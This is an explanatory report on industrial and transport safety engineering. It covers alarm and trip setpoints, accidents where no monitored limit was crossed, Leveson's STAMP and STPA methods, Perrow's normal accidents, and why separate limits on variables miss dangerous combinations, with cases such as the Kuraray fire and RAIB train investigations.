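# Accidents in Which No Safety Limit Was Crossed

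## Operating limits and the accidents they are meant to prevent

Engineers protect many hazardous systems, such as chemical reactors, nuclear power stations and aircraft, by continuously measuring a few quantities and acting when one passes a preset limit. If a reactor gets too hot, for example, an alarm sounds and an operator or a machine cools it. These measured quantities are called monitored variables. Envelope protection means keeping a system safe by holding every monitored variable within its limits.

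In some accidents, every reading stays within its limits until it is too late to prevent the loss. The instruments may measure the wrong quantity, or parts that each look normal may be dangerous in combination. STAMP, an influential accident model, attributes losses to inadequate control over the behaviour of the whole system as well as to broken parts. Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they choose which properties to check and decide what they can conclude if every check passes.

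### One temperature, from normal to dangerous

A hypothetical chemical reactor normally runs at 100 to 120 °C, the example of a normal range given in *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*. The other numbers here are invented. Laboratory tests put the reactor's failure point at about 190 °C, where the mixture begins to decompose too fast for any cooling to stop. If the ordinary cooling fails, the temperature rises by at most 5 °C a minute.

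Between 100 and 120 °C, the control system makes small adjustments and nobody needs to worry. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Operating Limits* ties the edges of such a range mainly to product quality and efficient running. They often have little to do with danger. A safe operating limit, by contrast, is the declared value beyond which people treat the variable as dangerous. In our plant, this limit is 180 °C, ten degrees below the laboratory figure in case that figure is slightly off.

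An alarm sounds at 130 °C, but the alarm itself does nothing to the reactor. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts the operator's response as part of the alarm function, along with the sensor and whatever valve or switch the operator uses. If the temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, the operator has half an hour before it reaches 145 °C, but only three minutes at the worst rate.

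At 145 °C a trip closes the feed and opens an emergency cooling valve, without any action by the operator. A trip is one kind of interlock, which is any device or program that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. Other interlocks don't shut anything down, such as one that keeps the feed valve closed unless the stirrer is turning.

Nuclear plants use the same series of limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 guide to operational limits gives an example with a steady range, an alarm setting, a limit for normal operation, a trip setting and finally a safety limit. The example's temperature curve shows the trip as two points, one where the temperature reaches the setting and a later, hotter one where the corrective action starts to take effect.

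That gap is the main reason our trip is set at 145 °C rather than 179 °C. Suppose heat needs a minute to reach the thermometer through its protective pocket, the valve needs a minute to open, and the cold water needs a minute to take effect. In those three minutes the reactor can gain 15 °C. If the thermometer can also read up to 4 °C low, the highest setting that could work is 180 − 15 − 4 = 161 °C, and only while the equipment is as fast as when it was installed.

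Equipment slows down, though, as valves stick and thermometer pockets foul. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note for safety engineers, gives the usual rule of thumb that a trip should respond in less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. With the trip at 145 °C, the true temperature could already be 149 °C, which leaves 31 °C, or 6.2 minutes, before the safe operating limit. Our three-minute response takes just under half of that time. Dearden calculates that the rule allows the response time to grow by a tenth of its original value every year for ten years. Our response would then take six minutes, which is still within the 6.2 minutes available.

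He also finds the rule somewhat arbitrary. For clean equipment he suggests allowing about 2% growth a year, which would let our plant set its trip at 157 °C. The trip setting therefore depends partly on a guess about how fast a valve will age.

Instrument error needs similar care. The preface to ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a recommended practice from a society of instrument engineers, says that American nuclear plants in the 1970s reported many trip settings outside their permitted values. The plants had not allowed enough for drift, the slow wandering of an instrument away from its calibration. US regulations now require a trip setting that corrects the situation before the variable exceeds its safety limit. In NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the American nuclear regulator endorses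 a standard that calls for an error allowance covering 95% of cases with 95% confidence.

Even then there is room for disagreement. In an NRC example, a sensor's maker specifies a drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant recalibrates it every 24 months. If the drifts over the four six-month periods all go the same way, they add up to 1%. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.5%. For a thermometer with a 200 °C range, these drifts are 2 °C and 1 °C.

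### What the method takes for granted

The arithmetic above assumed that somebody knew to worry about temperature. The Chemical Processing article reports that safety audits find tables of limits with critical variables missing, such as the temperature in a reactor, often because the people who drew up the table never compared it with the plant's hazard study, where their colleagues had identified those variables. An auditor can catch that omission by comparing the two documents, but a danger that nobody thought of will be missing from both.

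The dangerous quantity must also be one that an instrument can measure. The IAEA wants limits on directly measurable values where possible, stated so that it is clear whether a breach has occurred. This can be hard to do. In the IAEA's own worked example, the important temperature is that of the cladding, the metal tube around the nuclear fuel, but the monitored variable is the temperature of the coolant. A calculated relationship connects the two, so the protection depends on how accurate that relationship is.

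The estimated failure point can also be wrong. Our figure of 190 °C came from tests on one mixture. If a contaminant made the mixture decompose at 125 °C, the reactor could be lost before the alarm sounded at 130 °C, even with every instrument working correctly. The IAEA asks for conservative safety limits, so that exceeding a single one does not lead to unacceptable consequences. This protects against a modest error in the failure point but does little against an error of 65 degrees.

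Finally, there must be time to act. If the temperature could rise by 50 °C a minute, it could rise by 150 °C during our three-minute response. The trip would then have to be set at 26 °C, far below the reactor's operating range. No setting would work, so the plant would need faster equipment or a different process.

These conditions concern one variable at a time. Even if all of them hold for every variable, a combination of individually acceptable values can still be dangerous, and there are mathematical limits on how well separate thresholds can guard against such combinations. Engineers do not rely on thresholds alone. The IAEA advises operators to bring a plant to a safe state without delay if they do not understand its condition or if it behaves in an unpredicted way. This rule can apply when no limit has been exceeded, but it depends on somebody noticing that something is odd.

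### Accidents without a threshold crossing

An accident without a threshold crossing is one in which every monitored variable stayed within its declared limits until the loss could no longer be prevented. Three parts of this definition are essential.

Without the word "monitored", this report would have almost no accidents to discuss, because some physical quantity crosses a critical value in practically every accident of this kind. A vessel bursts when the stress in its wall exceeds what the steel can bear, and a vapour cloud burns only after the concentration of fuel in the air has passed the point at which it can ignite. Envelope protection depends on whether the system was measuring the relevant quantity and comparing it with a limit at the time.

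The word "declared" is there because people choose the limits and can choose the wrong ones. The US Chemical Safety Board describes an example in *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), its report on a May 2018 fire at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. The reactor normally ran at 595 pounds per square inch and had alarms at 620 and 640. The company's documents gave 740 as the safe operating limit, which was also the pressure at which the emergency relief valve should open. Such valves can open a few percent above or below their setting. The pressure never reached the declared limit, but the valve opened at about 719 and released flammable ethylene towards people working nearby. The ethylene caught fire, and 23 workers were injured.

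No threshold was crossed in this accident if the documented figure of 740 is the only one that counts. But the pressure had been above the higher alarm for 87 minutes, and the CSB concludes that the operators could have prevented the release in that time by sending more vapour to the flare, where it would have burned safely. Kuraray told investigators that the alarm settings were also safe operating limits, although its procedures did not say so. It seems best to count any limit with a safety alarm or trip, whatever the documents call it, since the aim is to learn whether anyone had a usable warning from the readings. By that test the Kuraray fire is an ordinary accident, in which the warnings came and the response was inadequate.

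According to the Chemical Processing article, many alarm settings exist only to protect product quality, so an alarm does not by itself show that a safety limit was crossed.

The words about prevention exclude warnings that come too late. Suppose our reactor had only one alarm, at 180 °C. At the worst rate of heating, the mixture would be two minutes from decomposition when the alarm sounded, and the emergency cooling takes three minutes to work. The reading would leave its limits before the explosion, but too late for the cooling to prevent it. Engineers call the time available the process safety time. The glossary entry *Process Safety Time*, from the industry association EEMUA, follows an international standard in defining it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Dearden prefers to measure from the trip point, because nobody may be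 able to say when the trouble began. Under either definition, a loss is no longer preventable when the time left is shorter than the fastest effective response.

### Failed parts and crossed limits

People often say of a puzzling accident that "everything was working normally", which can mean that no component failed or that no limit was crossed. Either can be true without the other. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson mainly addresses the claim about components. She argues that traditional safety engineering treats accidents as chains of failures, while more and more losses come from interactions among parts that all work as designed. Her clearest example is software, which does not wear out and typically contributes to an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

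We can't infer what the instruments showed from whether a part failed. An accident can set off alarms even when no part has failed, or begin with a broken part and set off none. The table gives an invented example of each combination. "In time" means while the loss was still preventable.

| | A reading left its limits in time | No reading left its limits in time |
|---|---|---|
| **A part failed** | A cooling pump breaks. The temperature passes the alarm and the trip setting, but the emergency valve is stuck shut and the reactor bursts. | A thermometer sticks at 115 °C. The real temperature climbs until the reactor bursts, and the display never changes. |
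| **Every part met its specification** | A new recipe produces more heat than the old one. The trip acts at 145 °C as designed, but the emergency cooling was sized for the old recipe and cannot keep up. | Two tanks, one of acid and one of bleach, share a drain. Both have normal levels and temperatures. Operators empty them on the same afternoon, and chlorine gas forms in the drain, where there is no instrument. |

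Both examples on the right are accidents in which no threshold was crossed, but they call for different remedies. A second thermometer would very likely have exposed the stuck one, but a second level gauge on each tank would not have prevented the chlorine accident, because the gauges were already right. Someone had to recognize that the two tanks must never drain together, which is a rule about the whole plant rather than any one reading. Leveson defines a hazardous state as one in which a loss can occur under some conditions, so she would say that the plant was in a hazardous state before anyone opened a valve.

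The table counts a part that met its specification as not having failed, even if the specification was bad, as with the undersized cooling. Operators are harder to classify. Leveson points out that traditional analysis treats human error as a kind of component failure. On that view, the bottom row would have far fewer entries, because actions such as opening the drains would count as failures. The table therefore covers only equipment and software. What people did, and what they had reason to believe when they did it, needs to be described separately.

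### Three questions to ask of any case

Accident stories tend to grow neater with retelling, and "all the instruments were normal" is the sort of detail that survives whether or not it was true. Three questions help to check it:

1. Was the dangerous quantity monitored?
2. Did any reading leave its limits while the loss was still preventable?
3. Did any part fail to meet its specification?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the quantity was not monitored, which explains how the readings could have stayed normal. If it was monitored and the readings still stayed normal, the likely explanations are a faulty instrument, an instrument in the wrong place, or a limit set beyond the point where the danger begins. The answer to question 2 determines whether the case is an accident without a threshold crossing, and finding it requires a record of what the instruments showed and when. The answer to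 question 3 determines which row of the table the case belongs in.

For the Kuraray fire, the answer to the first two questions is yes. The plant monitored the pressure, which was above both alarms for well over an hour. The third answer is less clear. An interlock should have started extra cooling at 640 pounds per square inch but did not, because an operator had switched it off that morning while looking for the cause of a blocked flow (a closed manual valve) and nobody had switched it back on. The relief valve opened about 3% early, which the CSB treats as normal for such a valve. On this evidence the fire belongs at the bottom left of the table, since limits were crossed early enough to respond and no equipment clearly failed.

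## The STAMP accident model and its method of hazard analysis

STAMP stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Leveson proposed it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) as an alternative to explaining accidents as chains of failures.

### Chains of failures

Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018) illustrates a chain of failures with a pressurised tank. Moisture in the tank corrodes it, the weakened metal ruptures under the operating pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can try to break the chain at any link, for instance by keeping the tank dry, using thicker steel or putting a screen around it. The pressure gauge could have shown a normal reading throughout, so a chain of failures can describe some accidents well even when no threshold was crossed.

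Fault trees let analysts calculate the probability of a chain of events. Bell Laboratories developed them in 1961 to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces a tree from the original study. In it, a hot-water tank ruptures only if its relief valve fails to open and the gas burner fails to shut off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the valve fails to open on one demand in 1,000 and the burner's controls fail once in ten years. If the two failures are independent, the tank should rupture about once in 10,000 years.

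But real failures often share a cause. For example, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly installed oil plugs (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011).

Investigators must also choose which events to include and how to connect them. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to fly an approach named Rozo. The pilot then typed R into the flight computer, which called up a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations that connect the request with the typing error. For example, the captain skipped a check, the navigation chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon, and the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate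 codes. Each explanation is logically sufficient, so an investigator who stops at the first one will fix only one of seven problems.

Leveson's main complaint is that a chain of failures cannot explain an accident in which no part has broken, as in the chlorine example. She focuses on component interaction accidents, in which every part works as specified but the parts are unsafe together.

### Perrow's normal accidents

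Twenty years before STAMP, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 led him to this theory, which depends on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a disturbance spreads fast and there is little slack to stop it.

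A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Chemical and nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one place can spread somewhere unexpected.

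Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. Together the failures produced misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had been trained to.

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even though they may be very rare. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes. In systems prone to normal accidents, tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, but complex interactions require decisions by the people closest to the trouble, and he thinks an organisation can hardly do both. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

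Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two risk factors but reject his pessimism. They say that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts or extra safety devices. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety to the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also simplify a system. They can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or give two cables different plugs so that nobody can swap them. They also don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

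This is a little unfair to Perrow, who does recommend simpler and looser designs in his encyclopedia entry. He notes that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine, and that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control. The disagreement is over how far redesign can go. Perrow thinks some processes need complex interactions to work at all, and that owners keep tight coupling because it is economical. Dulac and colleagues reply that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they give no figures for how often. Their argument shows that nobody has proved these accidents inevitable, but it leaves open whether a nuclear or chemical company could afford to avoid them.

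### Safety and reliability

Perrow still starts from failures. In his theory, two or more of them, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Leveson holds that an accident may need no failure at all. (In 2004 she used Perrow's term "system accident" for this, which can confuse readers of both.)

Her claim depends on separating safety from reliability. A part's reliability is the probability that it will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. A valve that springs shut whenever the power fails is equally reliable on a plant's fuel line and on its cooling line, but its closing would make the plant safer in the first case and could destroy it in the second.

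People can also be safe without being reliable. Dulac and colleagues point out that operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that does not suit the situation. By the engineering definition, this is unreliable behavior.

Attempts to improve reliability can also introduce new faults. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control system in case one contained an error. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

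### The control loop

Because STAMP traces losses to inadequate control, its basic unit is a control loop, like the one in a thermostat.

The main example in Leveson and Thomas is a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. The computer is the controller, and the aircraft is the controlled process. Sensors provide feedback, such as the speed of the wheels and the weight on them. The computer uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the aircraft's current state (flying, rolling or stopped). A set of rules, the control algorithm, then selects a control action, such as a command to apply the brakes. The aircraft slows, the sensors register the change, and the loop repeats. A pilot who brakes manually is also a controller, whose process model is a mental picture of the aircraft's state and whose control algorithm consists of training and procedures.

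This loop can go wrong at any point while all the equipment works. The examples below build on scenarios in the handbook.

- On a very wet runway the tyres can ride on a film of water, so that the wheels barely turn. The sensor correctly reports a low wheel speed, but this feedback does not reveal that the aircraft has landed.
- During a skid the wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. If the software takes zero speed to mean that the aircraft has stopped, its process model is wrong and it stops braking too soon.
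- The control algorithm might require weight on both main wheels before braking. In a crosswind one side can touch down first, and the computer waits while the aircraft uses up runway.
- The computer can send the right control action at the right moment, but the hydraulic system may take a second or two to respond, as its specification allows.
- On ice, the brakes can grip the wheels exactly as commanded while the aircraft, the controlled process, slides on.

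Trouble can also arise when two controllers share a process. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, one pilot switched off his flight director, part of the automatic guidance, and assumed that his colleague would do the same, but the colleague did not. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft therefore entered a descent mode in which the automatic throttle did not control its speed. Leveson also cites Leplat's study of the steel industry, which found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred where people's areas of work overlapped, although these were only a small share of all work areas.

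### Managers and regulators as controllers

A plant manager's control actions include budgets, staffing and written procedures. Audits and incident reports are the feedback, and the manager's beliefs about the plant are the process model. Regulators control companies through rules and licences, and legislatures control regulators through laws and funding. At each level, instructions should pass down and information about their effects should return.

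Control in this sense does not imply obedience, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that anyone will follow an instruction just because the diagram has a line for it.

Information can get lost between levels. Kuraray's procedures, for example, did not identify the alarm settings as safe operating limits. In STAMP's terms, a constraint existed at one level of the company but did not properly reach the level below.

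Leveson draws one hierarchy for the people who develop a system and another for those who operate it, because each group needs information from the other. The engineers who designed early heart pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult, lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, so the safety analysis needed rechecking. Feedback is slower near the top of the hierarchy, where a new standard can take years. In the meantime, organisations can drift towards danger as people look for cheaper ways to work.

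Leveson reports that STAMP analyses of several accidents, including a friendly-fire shootdown and the contamination of a town's water supply, were more complete than the official reports. She calls this evaluation informal. The comparison is also weak evidence that the method could have prevented those accidents, because the decisions that contributed to an accident are easier to find after it has happened.

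### Limits are one kind of safety constraint

A safety constraint is a rule about the behaviour of the whole system that must hold to avoid a hazard. One example in Leveson's 2026 paper is that the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a particular value, which is a safe operating limit. The thermometer, trip and emergency valve in the previous section form a control loop whose process model is a single temperature. Envelope protection is therefore a special case of STAMP, and an engineer who adopts STAMP can keep every existing alarm.

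Many other constraints are relationships between conditions. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives the example that the power must never be on when the access door to a high-voltage source is open. Neither condition is dangerous by itself. A limit that kept the power off would make the equipment useless, and one that kept the door shut would prevent repairs. Another constraint in the paper is that pilots in a combat zone must always be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones, and there may be no instrument that measures whether they can.

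### The four steps of STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a procedure for finding such constraints, ideally before anyone has built the system. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, analysts take four steps:

1. They decide which losses to prevent and list the hazards that could lead to them. Turning each hazard around produces a safety constraint.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls what, with which commands and which feedback.
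3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in a particular context.
4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

A hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers can do something about. A release of toxic gas qualifies, but the wind that carries the gas towards a town does not. A vehicle getting too close to something is also a hazard, while brake failure is only one of its possible causes. Analysts who began with brake failure could easily overlook cases in which the vehicle gets too close even though its brakes work.

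In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that creates a hazard.
- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas say that these categories are provably complete. That is plausible for the form of a command, since a controller either gives it or does not, and a command can be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But analysts using the categories may still miss some contexts in which a command would be dangerous.

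Analysts using STPA deliberately consider the worst case. If braking during take-off could cause a crash, they record it as unsafe even if the pilots would probably notice and switch off the automatic brakes. This prevents a team from dismissing a danger because another safeguard exists. The analysis produces a long list of problems without probabilities, although analysts can rank them by the seriousness of the loss.

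### An automatic door on a train

Thomas demonstrates STPA on an automatic train door. The version here adapts his losses and hazards and invents most of the rest.

Passengers could fall out of the train, be hit by a closing door, or be unable to escape in an emergency. The corresponding hazards are that the doors open when the train is moving or away from a platform, that they close on someone in the doorway, and that people cannot get out when they need to. Another hazard is that the train moves while someone is caught in the doors.

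Suppose the control structure includes a computer that opens and closes the train's doors. When the doors are closed and locked, a light comes on in the cab and the driver can start the train. Slides titled *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* give a process model for a similar computer. The model has five variables. Four of them have three possible values each: the train's motion, its position, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. The fifth, the position of the door, has four. Every variable can be "unknown", so the designers must decide, for example, what the doors should do if the computer cannot tell whether the train is moving.

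That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations. The slides list four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), so a full table would have 1,296 entries for a single door. Many of these would be duplicates or irrelevant, but the number helps explain why Thomas wanted to automate part of the analysis.

The next table gives five unsafe control actions and the constraints that follow from them. The force and time limits are invented.

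| Unsafe control action | Safety constraint | Could a limit on one variable express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer does not open the doors when the train has stopped and passengers must evacuate. | The doors must open within 3 seconds if the train is stopped and an evacuation is necessary. | No. It depends on motion, the emergency and time. |
| The computer opens the doors while the train is moving. | The doors must stay closed whenever the train is moving. | No. It relates the doors to the train's motion. |
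| The driver starts the train too early, while someone is caught in the doors. | The train must not move until every doorway is clear. | No. It relates motion to what is in the doorway. |
| The computer reopens the doors for someone in the way but stops too soon. | The doors must keep reopening until the person is clear. | No. The right duration depends on the person. |
| The computer pushes the doors too hard against someone. | The closing force must never exceed 150 newtons. | Yes. |

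An engineer could avoid the "no" in the second row by creating a variable that equals 1 when the doors are open and the train is moving, and 0 otherwise, and setting its limit at 0. This would work, and many interlocks do something similar. But the engineer would first have to recognise that the combination was dangerous, and the purpose of the analysis is to identify such combinations.

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a train stops in a tunnel because of a fire on board. If the doors stay closed, the passengers are trapped, but if the doors open, people may climb down beside an electrified rail. No setting of the door computer removes both dangers. The designers might require staff to cut the current before the doors open, which adds a new controller and a new relationship to the analysis.

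In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the driver might start the train while somebody is caught in the doors. Perhaps the door sensors detect only objects above a certain thickness, and a hand is thinner than that. The doors lock, the light comes on, and the driver takes the light to mean that nobody is caught. Every device has met its specification, but the driver's process model is wrong.

A similar accident happened at Hayes & Harlington station, in west London, in July 2015. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reports in *Passenger accident at Hayes & Harlington station* (2016) that a passenger deliberately put her hand between the closing doors because she expected them to reopen. The doors locked with her hand between them, and the train dragged her for about 19 metres before she fell. RAIB concluded that the driver had either not made a final safety check or not made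 it carefully enough, and that the light in the cab may have misled him. RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station* adds that the driver and other staff at the company had believed the interlock would detect a hand.

A better check by the driver could have prevented the accident, so the sensors were not solely to blame. But the false belief was common among the staff, so retraining one driver would not have corrected it. *Summary of Learning 03* (2024), which draws together RAIB's investigations, warns that door systems still cannot always detect thin objects and calls for better ones. RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026) describes how a train pulled a passenger by the hand for about 12 metres along a platform in November 2024.

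### Did nothing fail?

A sceptic could say that "nothing failed" depends on too narrow a definition of failure, and that if train doors can lock on a hand without detecting it, the people who wrote the requirements failed. Perrow's list of things that can fail already includes designs and procedures as well as equipment and operators. An online article, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, suggests that the interface between two parts can also count as a part. An unsafe interaction would then be an interface failure, and component interaction accidents would no longer be a separate category.

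Leveson did not invent the narrower meaning of "failure", which is also used in fault tree analysis. Thomas explains that a failure there is an event in which a component does not operate according to its specification. Engineers who calculate failure rates need such a definition because they have to count failures. They have no comparable data on how often requirements are wrong. Thomas argues that a probability for a flawed requirement would merely show that the engineers had not finished their work. That seems too strong, since even a rough estimate could help a manager decide which requirements to review first, but he is right that an estimate cannot replace finding the flaw.

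The two kinds of problem also need different remedies, as the stuck thermometer and the shared drain did. If the specification allows a door sensor to miss a hand, a second sensor built to the same specification will miss the hand too.

Engineers need different methods to find bad requirements and component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method, they go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. Thomas objects that they will spend time on many harmless failures and never reach the dangerous situations in which every part works. Even if a bad requirement is called a "design failure", engineers still need another way to look for it.

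This criticism applies less to HAZOP, the process industry's standard hazard study, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, level or temperature deviated from its intended value. A deviation can occur even when no part has broken, and Leveson acknowledges that HAZOP covers more than failures. Only trials can show whether STPA finds dangers that a good HAZOP team would miss.

After any accident, an analyst using STAMP can say that control was inadequate, just as a sceptic can say that something failed. Neither statement is a prediction, so the case for STAMP has to be that looking for missing constraints helps engineers find problems they would otherwise overlook.

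Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Leveson herself traces design errors back to inadequate control over the development process, so she agrees that somebody went wrong earlier. The distinction still matters while the system is running, because a test or a monitor may be able to detect the change in a broken part's behavior, whereas a part built to a bad specification behaves as it always has. After a train dragged a passenger at Bushey station in 2018, the maintainer tested the doors with an object of the specified size, and RAIB reports that the doors reopened as required.

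## Why limits on measured variables cannot rule out every dangerous state

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d away, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops. If the driver reacts instantly but has no room to steer, the vehicle is safe only when d ≥ v²/(2a).

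Suppose a vehicle's maximum braking deceleration a on a dry road is 6 m/s². Engineers monitor its speed v and its gap d to a stationary obstacle separately, with limits of v ≤ 30 m/s and d ≥ 20 m. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 25 m is within both limits. But it needs 30²/12 = 75 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at more than 24 m/s even if the driver brakes as hard as possible.

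### Separate limits form a box

Sensible tests could have produced these limits. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s stops easily within a gap of 200 m, and one travelling at 10 m/s stops easily within a gap of 20 m. Both results are correct, but nobody has tested the high speed with the short gap.

Drug manufacturers face the same problem when they vary one setting at a time, such as temperature or mixing time, and find an acceptable range for each. A "design space" is the set of combinations of settings known to give a good product. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, explains in its published answers to manufacturers' questions that ranges found this way are not a design space.

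On a graph of speed against gap, separate limits on each variable form a rectangle, but the edge of the safe region is a curve. The rectangle's most dangerous corner combines the highest permitted speed with the shortest permitted gap, and the limits rule out every dangerous state only if that corner is safe. If the engineers keep the 20 m minimum gap, they must cap the speed at √(2 × 6 × 20), or about 15.5 m/s. If they keep the 30 m/s speed limit, they must require a gap of 75 m, even for cars moving slowly in a car park.

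| Speed and gap | Distance needed to stop | Within v ≤ 30 and d ≥ 20? | Within v ≤ 15.5 and d ≥ 20? | Is d ≥ v²/12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, 25 m | 75 m | Yes | No | No |
| 25 m/s, 200 m | 52 m | Yes | No | Yes |
| 15 m/s, 20 m | 19 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 m/s, 5 m | 0.75 m | No | No | Yes |

The original limits allow the crash in the first row. The stricter limits prevent it but also forbid the second and fourth rows, which are safe. Any speed and gap limits that prevent every crash will also forbid some safe states. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so if the highest allowed speed is safe with the smallest allowed gap, twice that speed is safe with four times that gap, but the speed limit forbids it.

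Separate limits work well when each variable becomes dangerous at a fixed value, regardless of the others. If a tank fails above a certain temperature or above a certain liquid level, and neither threshold depends on the other variable, then one limit on temperature and one on level can rule out every dangerous state without ruling out any safe ones. When the threshold for one variable depends on another, separate limits must allow some dangerous combinations, forbid some safe ones, or both.

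The remedy is a joint limit, in which the permitted value of one variable depends on another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars in which the required gap to the car in front depends on both cars' speeds. A car that gets too close must respond in a prescribed way, such as by braking, within a set time.

The formula also needs numbers that a speedometer doesn't measure. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists the rear car's response time, its comfortable braking rate and the hardest braking expected from the car in front. A response time of one second would add 30 m to our vehicle's 75 m. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these numbers as assumptions that set the balance between safety and usefulness. Cautious assumptions leave large gaps in traffic, but smaller gaps depend on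 the car in front not braking too hard.

### Two states with the same readings

A joint limit on speed and distance fixes the problem with separate limits, but it still depends on the braking rate. On ice, the braking rate might be only 2 m/s², and the vehicle would need 30²/(2 × 2) = 225 m to stop from 30 m/s. With a gap of 100 m, the driver could stop with 25 m to spare on a dry road, but on ice the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 22 m/s, even though the instruments show the same speed and distance in both cases.

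If a safe state and a dangerous state give the same current readings, no alarm rule that uses only those readings can tell them apart. The rule has the same input in both states and must make the same decision, so it either sounds a false alarm in the safe state or misses the dangerous one. This is true of a simple threshold, a joint limit, a neural network and a human expert who sees only those readings. A rule that sometimes sounds the alarm at random does no better, because it is equally likely to sound it in both states.

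The engineers can still choose whether to be too cautious or not cautious enough. If they always assume ice, the vehicle must keep a 225 m gap at 30 m/s, even on a dry summer road. This is safe as long as no road surface is more slippery than the ice they assumed.

RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) describes a similar problem on a railway. In October 2024, a train on a single-track line in mid-Wales was supposed to stop in a passing loop to let an oncoming train pass. About 730 m before its stopping point, it was travelling at 94 km/h (26 m/s). Full braking on good rails slows this type of train by about 0.88 m/s², which would have stopped it in roughly 390 m. In the loop it slowed by only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s², rates at which it needed about 870 to 1,180 m to stop. It ran through the loop and down a hill into the oncoming train, and a passenger died.

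The signalling system's safety model was based on the assumption that trains would brake at a predictable rate however slippery the rails were. RAIB lists the mismatch between this model and the trains' safety model as a possible underlying factor. The grip was low, but not exceptionally so for that stretch of line in October. A film of crushed leaves can make rails slippery even when it is too thin to see.

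The train did cross a threshold in this accident, though. The signalling system compares each train's speed and position with its limits, and it had automatically applied the full brakes about 640 m before the stopping point. The collision was still preventable then, because the train carried two devices for dropping sand on the rails to improve grip. The automatic one did not work, and the driver did not use the emergency one.

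In the two days before the collision, staff tested the automatic sander twice by pressing a button and watching for sand, and sand came out both times. RAIB found that the button could produce sand even when the sander had an electrical fault that might stop it working in service. It concluded that such faults probably caused the sander's failure.

### When past readings help

A rule can also use a record of earlier readings. Control engineers call a system observable if such a record is enough to work out its state. In our example, if the driver braked fully for one second, the speed would drop from 30 to 24 m/s on a dry road but only to 28 m/s on ice, so the two records would differ from then on.

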